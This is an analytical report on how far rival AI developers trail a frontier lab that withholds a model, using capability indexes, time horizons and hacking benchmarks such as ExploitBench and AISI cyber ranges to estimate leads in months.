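# How far behind rival AI labs are, and whether they will match a leader that holds a model back

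## What a lab needs to know before it holds a model back

A frontier lab is a developer whose best AI model is at or near the highest capability reached anywhere. When such a lab finishes a model, it usually sells access to everyone. But on 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, citing a large increase in capabilities. The company was most worried about the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The business newspaper Mint called the approach sensible, and added that Anthropic's rivals were bound to build models with similar hacking skills eventually.

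Holding a model back keeps a capability out of circulation only until another developer releases an equivalent. A lab considering this therefore has to judge how soon others will have the same capability and whether they will hold it back too. It has little information to go on, because rivals seldom announce what they have finished and may not yet know what they will do with it.

Others can obtain a comparable model without repeating the lab's research. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists several routes: independent development, theft, leaks, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), access bought through intermediaries, and the release of a comparable model by a competitor or a foreign developer. Commey gives each route its own rate of success and adds the rates together. If theft and independent development would each take two years on average, the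 expected wait for whichever comes first is one year. A lab that watches only its nearest competitor will therefore tend to overestimate how long it has.

### The other developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run closed labs, meaning customers use their models over the internet but never receive the parameters, the numbers set in training that make up the model. These labs follow one another closely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei was arguing that a six-week delay is a serious sacrifice, and shorter leads make it look more serious. Still, his figures give a rough scale, with close followers a few months behind and more distant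 ones up to a year behind.

A lab deciding whether to hold a model back needs to know how its rivals release their models, as well as how far behind they are. Open-weight developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish their models' parameters for anyone to download and run, and they cannot recall the copies. A closed competitor that catches up can withhold its model too, or release it and later cut off access. An open-weight developer eight months behind may therefore set a firmer limit on what withholding achieves than a closed competitor one month behind.

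Even an open-weight release does not let everyone use a model immediately, because large models need expensive hardware. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing its own model, Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its capacity.

### The range of release choices

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options for releasing a model into six levels, from most closed to most open. At the first, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. The second is staged release, in which the developer releases the system step by step and studies the effects between steps. The third is hosted access, in which people use the model through a website or app that the developer runs. The fourth is access through an API, an interface for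 programs, which lets customers build the model into their own software. At the fifth, outsiders can download the model's parameters, and at the sixth they also get the training data and code. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that the everyday term "open source" covers both of the last two levels, despite this difference.

A developer can also make a limited release, giving a model to vetted users but not to the public. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* names launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extends access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The case for limited release is that giving everyone access on the same day favours attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) describes how a defender has to build and test a patch for a flaw, while an attacker only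 has to exploit it.

However, the parameters of a hosted model can leak. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the parameters later, but they leaked after 12 days.

A lab can also release a model with safeguards instead of withholding it completely. In June 2026, less than three months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a public model of the same class with restrictions on hacking and sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic kept a less restricted version for a small group. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes them as two configurations of a single model. Fable had additional safeguards and was available to everyone. A lab can therefore release a model while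 withholding part of it, so a rival that wants to match the leader's restraint first has to work out which part of the leader's policy to match.

### Withholding and pausing

Withholding means not making a finished model generally available, whether it stays inside the company or goes to selected users. A pause means stopping or slowing the development of more capable models. People at the labs have argued over both. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, those sources described a debate over whether future frontier models should stay internal and whether the companies should keep training new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

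Withholding a model and pausing development affect a lead differently. A lab that withholds a model can continue development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a lab that divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research, and whose research speeds up as its models improve. In such a lab, a strong model still speeds up work on its successor when it is withheld. Withholding also frees chips for research that would have served the public, although the lab forgoes revenue that pays for chips. Withholding can therefore widen the leader's true lead while its public lead shrinks. During a pause, the leader stops advancing and its followers narrow the gap.

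Anthropic's measures of November 2026 include both withholding and pausing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company held back the general release of new advanced models, which is withholding. It also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, which is a short pause. And it promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models. This last rule is aimed at that research use, which is how a withheld model extends a lead.

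*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes an October post in which Amodei estimated that keeping Mythos off the market for four months had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of a lead that was only several months long. This need not contradict the point about internal use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) uses the phrase "commercial lead", which depends on what customers can buy. A lab can lose much of that lead by withholding a model for four months, even if its researchers use the model throughout.

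Rivals can also verify a withheld release more easily than a training pause, because they can see for themselves that a model they have heard of is not on sale. In the same blog post, the author objects that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date for training, so outsiders have only the company's word for the pause. The author concedes, though, that the company had disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

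Pausing development slows followers more than withholding a model does. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American development would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and weaker algorithms to steal. Withholding a model cuts off public access to its outputs, but a thief can still take the lab's newer methods and parameters.

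### What it means to be behind

Any statement about a lead requires a measure of capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a few hundred programming problems scored by the share a model solves. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of skills and can no longer separate a leader from a follower once the best models solve nearly all its tasks. A capability index statistically combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. The frontier rose about 12.5 ECI points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). At that rate, a model 10 points behind is nearly ten months behind.

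A time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

Even when models have scores, there are several ways to measure how far behind a follower is. Suppose that on 1 January Lab A finishes a model that scores 150 on some index, and releases it on 1 April. Lab B finishes a model with the same score on 1 September and releases it on 1 October. By then, A's best released model scores 159, and B is gaining 1.5 points a month.

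| Measure | On 1 October | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 9 points | How much better is the leader's model today? |
| Calendar lag, by release dates | 6 months | How long ago did the leader offer what the follower offers now? |
| Development lag | 8 months | How far apart are the labs in their research? |
| Catch-up time | 6 to 12 months | How long could the leader stand still and remain ahead? |

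Calendar lag is the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. Outsiders mostly have to measure it from release dates. Development lag is the same gap measured from when the labs finished their models. In the example, it is two months longer than the gap between releases because A held its finished model for three months before releasing it and B held its model for one.

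Catch-up time is a range because it depends on where B's progress comes from. At a steady 1.5 points a month, B closes the 9-point gap in six months. But suppose only 0.3 of those monthly points come from B's own research and the other 1.2 come from diffusion, that is, from A's ideas, outputs and former staff. If A stops, B has less left to learn from A as the gap closes. If diffusion shrinks in proportion to the gap, B needs about twelve months.

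Gan defines the gap, the calendar lag and the catch-up time in much the same way and uses the same proportions, with a follower six months behind needing 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. Both figures are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not evidence about any actual lab. But in the model, the same lag can produce very different catch-up times. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 4.4.

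A lab that plans to withhold a model but keep developing should start from the development lag. If A finishes a new model today and the past pattern holds, B will finish its equivalent in eight months and release it in nine. B may take longer, though, because it can't train on the outputs of a model it can't access. A lab considering a pause should look at the catch-up time instead.

### What a wrong estimate costs

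Suppose A expects a nine-month lead and gets three months. It has turned away customers, and the organisations it chose to help may be only halfway through their repairs when a comparable model appears. For Commey, a head start is useful only if the chosen defenders have their protection in place before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the public release. Withholding also delays defenders whom the lab did not choose. If well-funded attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary software maintainers do, it delays the maintainers more than the attackers. A lab that overestimates its lead will overlook these problems and think withholding is more useful than it is.

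A government could make the same mistake. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough to make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter. If he is right and the US government relied on that lead, China would catch up before the safety work was finished.

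By contrast, a lab that believes a rival is only weeks behind sees little point in holding a model back, and has a reason to shorten its tests and hurry the next model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites the industry's objection that a lab which slows its research may lose its leadership to a rival. A lab can underestimate how long it can pause by confusing a rival's current lag with the time the rival needs to catch up. In Gan's scenario, a leader that treated the six-month lag as the limit on its pause would restart with half of its time unused.

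A lab can also go wrong by misjudging what its rivals will do. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one lab slows to the pace that would suit all of them together, the others slow only part of the way, so a lab that expects them to match it fully will be wrong. Amodei is more hopeful. He says other companies adopt responsible practices once job candidates start choosing Anthropic for them, and that this pull is stronger when Anthropic leads. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and a rival gives up less by copying a practice that attracts staff than by forgoing months of sales. But if he is even partly right, a lab that assumes nobody will follow may release a model that its rivals would have joined it in withholding.

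A lab can discover more easily that it has overestimated its lead than that it has underestimated it. If it is holding a model back and a rival releases an equivalent one sooner than expected, the lab sees its mistake and can release its own model the same day. But when a lab releases a model because it thinks its lead is short, rivals can study the model and train on its outputs. They then catch up sooner than they otherwise would have, which makes the low estimate appear to have been right.

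## Measuring the gap from public test scores

Most estimates of how far apart developers are start from their released models' benchmark scores. To convert those scores into months, an analyst puts all the models on one scale, notes the best score each group of developers had reached by each date, finds how much earlier the leading group first reached the trailing group's best score, and averages that delay over a period. The analyst's choices in these steps can change the answer by several months.

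### One scale for many tests

Two models have rarely taken all the same tests. Schools have a similar difficulty when pupils sit different exam papers. One solution, item response theory, estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put AI models in the place of pupils and whole benchmarks in the place of questions. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

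score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast scores climb from there. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. A model with a capability of 2 should score 50% on it and a model at 2.5 should score 82%. Two stronger models, at 3.5 and 4, are just as far apart in capability, but they should score 98.9% and 99.8%. Only a harder benchmark can tell them apart.

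A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Because some models have been tested on both older and newer benchmarks, an analyst can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmark.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. If every capability and every difficulty went up by ten, the predicted scores would stay the same. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale to one benchmark, WinoGrande. The ECI uses the same method, but Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

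The fit does not use release dates, so the frontier's steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It later estimated 14 points a year for the period since September 2024.

A single score per model doesn't show what each lab is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. A follower could be six months behind on the index but level with the leader in the skill that made the leader hold its model back.

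The scores also change after publication. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results for one model can change the scores of other models whose own results have not changed.

### From scores to months

A hypothetical open-weight model released on 1 May 2026 with an ECI score of 153.8 would have a calendar lag of 141 days, or 4.6 months, which is the time since the frontier passed that score. In the scores that Epoch AI published with its analysis of the longest leads, the frontier did so on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 (153.75) and GPT-5.2 Pro (154.72). On a chart of scores against time, the lag is the horizontal distance between open-weight models and the frontier.

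The vertical distance is the capability gap. The best public model on 1 May was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.3, so the open-weight model was 7.5 points behind. If the frontier gains 15 points a year, that gap equals six months of progress.

The two answers differ because GPT-5.5 Pro was only eight days old when the open-weight model came out. Before GPT-5.5 Pro's release on 23 April, the best score was 157.9. If the same open-weight model had come out on 22 April, its gap would have been 4.1 points, equivalent to 3.3 months, and its calendar lag would have been 4.3 months. Coming out nine days later nearly doubles the vertical estimate but adds only nine days to the horizontal one. When no new model raises the best score, the gap in points stays the same, but the calendar lag of a follower that releases nothing new grows by a day every day.

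The calendar lag applies to a level that the follower has already reached. A lab that has just finished a record-setting model wants to know how long followers will take to reach a level that none of them has reached, so the gap in points is more informative. But converting that gap into months assumes that followers will advance at the frontier's past rate. At the slower rate from *Frontier Lag*, 12.5 points a year, followers would take 7.2 months to close the 7.5-point gap instead of six.

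### How far behind open-weight models are

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the best models since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 came out. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

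Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11). For each day, the analysts took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To judge significance, they repeatedly drew a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, refitted the index and compared the two models. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the draws, they counted it as having caught up.

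That rule is generous, because an open-weight model that loses to an older closed model in 94 draws out of 100 still counts as its equal. A model with few test results also passes more easily, because its score is less certain. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The gap in points supports the longer figure, since 8 points is between six and seven months of progress at 14 or 15 points a year. Six months is therefore the better central estimate on this index, though a lab that wants to be cautious could plan on four.

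The rise from three months to four does not establish that open-weight models have fallen further behind. Four months is well inside the earlier interval, and the October analysis averaged across score levels, while the May analysis averaged across days.

Averaging across days matters because the lag grows steadily until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops. On 15 July 2026, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's later list of scores was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 152.0. The frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so the lag was 7.9 months. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. The frontier had passed that level on 5 March 2026, so the lag fell to 4.4 months. Measuring only on the days when followers release models therefore gives shorter lags than measuring every day.

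Uncertainty in a single score can also change the estimated lag by months. Kimi K3's score has a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7, and its lag would be 7.1 months at the bottom of that range and 2.8 months at the top. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the lag, because many of the errors affect all models alike and cancel in a comparison, which is why Epoch's analysts compared models within the same random draw. Still, an estimate for a single release can easily be wrong by a month or two.

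The May result was still Epoch's latest general estimate in late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, includes newer results that show longer gaps for particular skills. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and in October they were six to seven months behind in hacking skills.

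### Converting time horizons

Time horizons offer a second route to a lag. Epoch AI works with the logarithm of the horizon because progress is then roughly a straight line, which amounts to saying that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The lag is the number of doublings between follower and leader, multiplied by the time each doubling takes:

lag = log₂(leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon) × doubling time

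Suppose the leader's model has a 50% time horizon of six hours and the follower's has one of two hours. The leader's horizon is three times as long, a gap of 1.58 doublings. If the leader's horizon doubles every four months, the follower is 6.3 months behind. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, estimated in January 2026 that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the follower is 4.6 months behind.

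An older doubling time would give a much longer lag. Ho and colleagues note that METR's researchers found a possible speed-up in 2024, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. At seven months per doubling, a threefold ratio means a lag of 11 months. The calculation should use the leader's own rate since it had the follower's present horizon, because the lag is the time the leader took to advance from that horizon to its current one. For a follower less than a year behind, that excludes the slower rates of earlier years.

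Errors in the horizons matter about as much. If the follower's true horizon is three hours rather than two, the ratio drops from three to two, and the lag at a four-month doubling time drops from 6.3 months to four. Time horizons are also only a partial check on the index, because the two measures should mostly agree about who is ahead. In Ho and colleagues' data, a model's capability score predicted the logarithm of its time horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit).

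### The leading closed labs

The gaps between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are shorter than the open-weight lag and harder to measure. In late-2025 data from Ho and colleagues, the ten best models were within about 0.2 capability units of one another. The frontier was then gaining 0.55 units a year, so that spread equals a little over four months of progress.

How often the top model on the index changes also suggests how close the race is. GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's run, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

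In many of those changes, a company replaced its own model. Epoch AI lists 17 record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, and only nine of them took the lead from another company. The table shows the number of days from each leader's latest record to a rival's first higher score.

| Leader's latest record | First rival to pass it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), 29 February 2024 | 352 |
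| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), 29 February 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI), 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), 13 May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), 20 June 2024 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), 20 June 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI), 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| o1 (OpenAI), 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), 31 March 2025 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), 31 March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI), 16 April 2025 | 16 |
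| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI), 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 9 June 2026 | 47 |

The median is 42 days, counted from the leader's last record before a rival took the lead. This understates how long a lab could withhold a model before a rival matched it, because it leaves out the leader's earlier records, which rivals took longer to beat. OpenAI's o3, for example, came out in April 2025, and no other company scored higher until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, 216 days later. By then, OpenAI had beaten its own record three times.

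For a lab holding a model back, a more useful measure is how long each record stood before any other company beat it. The same list has 12 records set between September 2024 and April 2026 that another company later beat. They stood for a median of about 104 days, or three and a half months. The shortest lasted 16 days, and the longest, set by o3, lasted 216.

Small differences in score can decide these counts. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days, which was a match for practical purposes. The last row of the table is just as uncertain. It relies on Claude Fable 5's 0.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro in the record list, where each score has an interval about six points wide. In Epoch AI's earlier published scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points, and Anthropic had not taken the lead.

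Overtaking times also describe only the fastest rival. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Google passed that score after 103 days, Anthropic after 182, xAI after 194, Meta after 244, Moonshot after 256 and DeepSeek after 358. A leader worried about the first equivalent model from anyone should use Google's time. Moonshot's time is more relevant if the concern is models that anyone can download, and the later arrivals also matter if the aim is to keep the capability from becoming common. The fastest rival also differs from one record to the next. DeepSeek was the first company to beat o1-mini's score, after 130 days, with its open-weight R1.

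All these counts run between release dates, and unreleased models may change the order of the labs as well as the distances.

### Where followers catch up

Followers close the gap more in some skills than in others. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses data from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations, from March 2024 to September 2026.

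They found that a developer's new model improves most where its previous one was furthest behind the best rival. If a developer was 10 rating points further behind in one category than in another, its next release gained about 4.8 points more in the weaker category, after allowing for each developer's usual progress in a category and for general progress in each quarter. The relationship was clearly positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test. Chance could produce part of this pattern, since an unluckily low rating tends to be followed by a higher one, but they tested for this and concluded that noise alone did not explain the pattern.

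The field has also become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the crowding did not come only from a few labs releasing many similar models.

A leader that is ahead in one conspicuous skill should therefore expect rivals to work on that skill. Announcing a withheld model may encourage them further by showing them where they are behind, though Raman and colleagues did not test that. They found a pattern but did not establish that competition on the leaderboard causes it. Some differences also last. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was consistently stronger or consistently weaker than its overall level in every quarter.

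The shrinking rating gaps are weaker evidence about the frontier skills that cause labs to withhold models. Voters judge answers to their own questions, and once several models answer those well, their ratings may converge even if one model is much better at long or difficult work and its lead there hasn't shrunk.

A rival's speed-up is also slow to show in public scores. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the field's pace of progress, and with a realistic amount of noise their method took two to three months to detect it. When they simulated steady progress, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. A lead of three or four months could be mostly gone before the index clearly showed the change.

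### Problems with public benchmarks

Because the questions in a public benchmark are available to everyone, a developer may train on them by accident or keep adjusting a model until its score rises. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for public ones. The open-weight lag may therefore be longer than Epoch AI estimates.

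Open-weight models lag closed ones by almost twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions are not openly available, as on public ones. The lag can be measured by setting a series of score thresholds on each benchmark and counting the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open-weight model doing so. By this measure, the lag in 2026 was about four to six months across nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months across eight private ones. On both sets it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it has grown since.

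The private figure has faults of its own, and several of them make it too long:

- Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the data. A faulty set-up at the host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing.
- Some private benchmarks are not fully private. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and other closed labs have received the questions of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests whenever someone ran their models on them.
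- The first model to cross a threshold is often one that had a lucky run. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at an early crossing.

The true lag is probably between the two figures, and Epoch's estimate of six months under the stricter rule falls in that range. The lag may be longer for practical work, because benchmarks tend to use tasks with answers that a computer can check, and developers train on such tasks even when they never see a test question. The large closed labs also learn from many more paying customers, an advantage that no benchmark measures well.

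Indexes built from different benchmarks can disagree about the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures the lag on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each open-weight model that beat all earlier ones, the chart gives the time since a closed model first reached the same score. The lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, fell to a low of 2.2 months in April 2026, and was 3.4 months in June 2026. On this index, the gap seems to be clearly shrinking. The table gives the lag for the three models behind these figures, calculated the same way from their ECI scores.

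| Open-weight model | Released | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

The ECI shows the opposite trend. The chart's notes suggest one reason to distrust its early values. The Artificial Analysis index relies on benchmarks that are hard for today's models, so models from 2023 all score low and their order is unreliable. The 9.8-month figure comes from matching DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which was already nine months old. None of this explains the disagreement about the 2026 models, which is too large to come from rounding or release dates. Much of it must come from the choice of benchmarks, and some may come from training for particular tests.

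Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in September to include more material that developers cannot see in advance, and plans to increase that share in the next version. If developers of open-weight models have been tuning their models for the public tests, their measured lag should grow as the share of hidden material increases.

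## Measuring the gap in hacking ability

A lab usually withholds a model because of one skill, which for Mythos Preview was hacking. Rivals may trail by more or less in that skill than they do on a general index.

Chinese open-weight models provide examples of both errors. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model six months older, but its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, the overall gap understated the gap in hacking ability. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind the frontier on the ECI, but CAISI scored it at 32% on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets in attacking known flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according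 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* (2026).

Testers can measure hacking more easily than most dangerous skills, because a computer can check whether an attack on a test system worked. They distinguish finding a vulnerability, a weakness in a program, from developing an exploit, a working attack that uses it. An attacker needs both, and a model can be far ahead in one and hardly ahead in the other.

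### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, using a modified version of the method behind the ECI. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development. The scores came from public leaderboards, the labs' own reports and government testers' charts. Epoch also allowed for tasks that no model could complete. For example, ExploitGym contains 898 real vulnerabilities, but its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of them permit a full attack. A model that exploits 65% of them therefore gets full marks.

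The best scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

*How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis from May 2026, estimates a much smaller lead. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to the best scores before Mythos Preview and calculates how many months ahead of that trend the new model's score came. The median across benchmarks was 0.75 months for Mythos Preview and 1.36 months for GPT-5.5. Even at the 90th percentile of the estimate, Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months ahead.

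The author's best evidence came from CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger 1,507 known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, a difference of about 20 tasks. Mythos Preview's score was almost exactly what the earlier trend predicted.

Epoch's interval starts above the blog's 90th percentile, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The two analyses used different evidence. The blog assumes that CyberGym still has room at the top, whereas Epoch's analysts suspect that the best models have already reached its practical ceiling. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports later figures from Z.ai that support Epoch's suspicion. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, though, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.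 If two models can score about the same on CyberGym but differ this much at writing exploits, CyberGym scores can't rule out a jump by Mythos Preview.

Some of the confusion came from testing different versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch found that several early results came from an unfinished version that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The first comparisons with GPT-5.5 also came before ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview made two of its largest gains.

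Epoch's estimate is therefore the better one for exploit development, but it is imprecise, with an interval that runs from three months to more than a year. Some of its data come from the developers, including a benchmark built by Anthropic that showed one of the largest jumps. The blog does show that, on the tests available in early May, GPT-5.5 was about level with a model that the public could not use. GPT-5.5 was also four to five times cheaper per token (labs charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word).

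Neither analysis is much use for measuring the gap in finding vulnerabilities, because the best models already score near the maximum on every good benchmark for it. Epoch's analysts looked at public records instead. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the increase may be due to more searching rather than a better model. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

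Other models may already have been close in this skill. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that when the security company Semgrep tested models on one common type of flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and the best Claude set-up scored 37%. The score combines how many flaws a model finds with how many of its reports are correct. The Claude set-ups used Anthropic's Opus models, so the test doesn't show that GLM-5.2 had caught up with Mythos Preview, the withheld model. But the result does make it hard to assume a seven-month lead in finding flaws.

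### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested hacking ability since 2023. It measures time horizons for security tasks in much the same way as METR does for software. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that these time horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, AISI cut the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin.

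AISI could not say whether the two models' results were the start of a faster trend or a single jump. Both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, so the horizon method could no longer measure the gap between them.

Measured hacking ability also depends heavily on how many tokens testers allow. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated before Mythos Preview that hacking horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The larger budget raised the same model's horizon by 1.76 doublings, which equals ten months of progress at that rate. A leader tested with a large budget could therefore appear most of a year ahead of an equally capable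 follower tested with a small one.

AISI also tests whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How good is Mythos?* reports that in the first results, Mythos Preview completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 2. No earlier model had finished, but Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 28 steps in its best attempt, so the description "first to finish" made the improvement look larger than it was.

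In AISI's May results, Mythos Preview completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The results improved because AISI had by then tested the stronger of the two versions Epoch describes. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

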